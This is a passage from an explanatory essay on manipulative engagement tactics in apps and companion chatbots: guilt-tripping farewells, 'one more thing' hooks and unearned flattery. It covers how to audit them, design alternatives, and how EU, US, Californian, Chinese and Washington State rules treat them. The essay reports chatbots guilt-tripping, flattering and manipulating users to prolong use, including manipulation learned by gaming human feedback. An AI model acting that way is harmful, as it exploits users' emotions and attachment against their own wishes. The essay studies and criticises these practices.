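| Subscribers who, asked the next day, wish they had left at once | 600 | 2,200 |

After two weeks, the second farewell looks like a clear winner to the company. It adds 1.3 minutes per goodbye, or 260,000 minutes a month across the group. It doesn't seem to affect cancellations, because the groups differ by only 10, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 35 between groups of this size.

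After 90 days the gap in cancellations is 300, far more than chance would explain, and the company is losing $3,600 a month in subscriptions. The extra minutes earn nothing if everyone pays a flat fee. If the app also carried advertising, the 260,000 extra minutes would offset the loss at about 1.4 cents a minute. Above that rate the manipulative farewell is profitable, even though 1,600 more people regret staying. So an audit has to measure regret directly rather than infer it from cancellations.

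Minutes of use also don't distinguish people who stay out of interest from those who stay out of politeness or to complain, so an audit should start from what people said they wanted. It can count how many goodbyes the app accepted the first time, how long people took to leave, and how many changed their minds. It should later ask people in neutral words about any regret, and track cancellations for months.

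An audit should also measure how much recognising the tactic weakens it. Suppose that 4,000 of the people who got the "one thing" farewell realised that it was a hook and stayed 1.2 minutes on average, while the other 6,000 stayed 1.7. Compared with the plain farewell's 0.2 minutes, the hook added 1.0 minutes for people who recognised it and 1.5 for people who didn't. Recognition may not be what made the effect a third smaller, because people who spot hooks may be less likely to stay anyway. An auditor could test this by explaining the tactic to a random half of the group, much as DISARM's researchers did with labels. If a design still holds people after a clear explanation, telling users about it will not be enough.

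Like the experiment with Jessie, this one lacks a third message for comparison, one that is friendly and invites a reply without holding anything back. To check praise, auditors would have to ask competent judges how much the work deserves, without telling them what the app told the writer. The mild dark pattern worked best on less educated people, so an average over all users could hide how strongly it affects them.

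Companies already run many of these comparisons. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that dark patterns spread because companies have found them profitable in private tests. They propose that regulators use the same kind of test to identify designs manipulative enough to be illegal, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, include such audits in its settlements with companies. Checking only the wording would take less work but miss a lot, as Shen and colleagues found when they ran automatic tools on their chatbots' language.

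### Designs that let people go

The simplest improvement is to accept a goodbye as the user's decision. The app can reply only "Bye, good luck with the chapter" and save any useful remark for the next visit. If Denise wants to cancel, one screen can state what she will lose and when, with the cancel and keep buttons equally visible. The wellness companion Flourish already lets users leave without pressure, but nobody has shown whether this changes how long people keep using it, which a competitor would want to know.

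Alberts and colleagues' participants had similar wishes. They wanted machines to "stay in their role" and speak neutrally and concisely, and they wanted a way to tell an app to stop. One complained that you can talk such things over with a friend but can't tell an app that a simple reminder is enough. Based on these comments, the researchers recommend that interfaces be open about the intentions behind them, let people negotiate how the app addresses them, and not assume that people need help. They did not build or test an interface that follows this advice.

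An interface should be able to stay warm without giving unearned praise, because the two seem to have different effects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the endorsement caused the damage, not a friendly tone, and on the Social Sycophancy Scale only obsequiousness was associated with lower trust. A reply to Denise could show friendly interest in the story and still give her something she can check, by naming a line of dialogue that works, explaining why, and pointing out that the opening takes two pages to reach it.

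Removing flattery may also be technically easy. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. But the simulation involved no real users, and someone with a delusion might argue with a less agreeable chatbot or switch to another.

People may not choose the better design. Hall and Hart's participants liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, and most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose a sycophantic one. Letting users set the tone, as some of Alberts and colleagues' participants wanted, may therefore change little. A company that drops flattery on its own may lose users to one that keeps it, which is a reason for rules that bind every company.

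### European law counts people who cannot resist

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour, or that have this effect. To fall under the ban, the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, breaking it can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

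Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, covers people who are not conscious of a technique and people who are aware of it but can still be deceived or "are not able to control or resist" it. European lawmakers therefore did not share Susser and colleagues' assumption that people can adjust for an influence once they know about it. Klenk's Zaire, the marketing expert, fits the recital's description.

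A user's awareness does not excuse the design in Europe, but other conditions will excuse many designs. The article itself refers to an *informed* decision, so a company could argue that someone who sees through a guilt trip is well informed and merely weak-willed. The recital contains a good answer, but a court would have to accept it, because recitals help courts to interpret an article and create no duties of their own. The condition of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Another $12 for a writing app or an extra minute with a chatbot would not meet it, but months of guilt that keep a vulnerable person in a distressing attachment might. The recital also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising.

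The ban could apply to a chatbot that picked up flattery in training, despite the word "purposefully". It covers the effect of a technique as well as its objective, and the recital does not require an intention to cause harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, say that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback.

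Older consumer law is sometimes stricter about openly emotional appeals. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders, in all circumstances, from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. This is illegal even though the seller hides nothing and the customer may see exactly what is going on. A chatbot's "I exist solely for you" is a similar appeal, but the directive's wording covers a trader's livelihood, not a chatbot's imaginary feelings.

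### American law asks whether people could have avoided the harm

In the United States, it matters more whether the user recognises the tactic. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, but it is hard to argue that a user who sees through a tactic was deceived. The remaining option is to show that the practice is unfair. Under a test Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

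Courts have held that consumers can reasonably avoid a harm if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to avoid it. A user who recognises a hook has reason to anticipate at least some of the harm, so the remaining question is whether they have the means to avoid it. If there is a working "End Conversation" button beside the hook, a company could plausibly say that the user was free to press it. If the cancel button is three menus deep, a user who recognises the guilt trip still has to go through the menus.

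University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up paper by Strahilevitz and others, "Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?" The researchers asked people to protect their privacy as well as they could in the settings of a video-streaming site. Several common dark patterns, such as obstruction and preselected options, still got people who understood the task and were trying to do it to give up private information. This weakens the argument that motivated consumers can look after themselves. But the study tested confusing and tiring designs, and nobody has done the same test with compliments.

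The law is also limited because it requires injury. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which could apply to an app with millions of users. But emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Money wasted on unwanted subscriptions is therefore much easier to count as injury than guilt is.

This helps to explain why the clearest American action against confirmshaming came in a case about subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime and bars Amazon from labelling it "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The FTC objected to that label even though customers could easily read it. A broader FTC rule would have made cancelling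 as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

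None of this stops a chatbot from telling an adult that it will be lonely. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also relies on reminders and on procedures for users at risk of suicide. Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, hundreds in all, and that most rely on the kind of reminder Luria criticises.

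De Freitas suggested to Karpas that regulators might decide which tactics are acceptable by looking at those that influence people imperceptibly. That test would cover lines like "one more thing" but could miss guilt trips that users see and give in to. A rule about what services do avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what any particular user noticed. China's internet regulator took this approach in a draft published in December 2025, which would require companion services to offer an easy way out, not to obstruct users who want to leave, and to stop promptly when a user asks, by button or in words.

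Washington State's House Bill 2225, enacted in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to addressing the tactics in the companion-app experiments. It will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. These include simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account, and praising users excessively to foster attachment or prolong use. The protection covers minors who recognise the manipulation as well as those who don't. It does not cover adults, and someone will have to decide how much praise is excessive.
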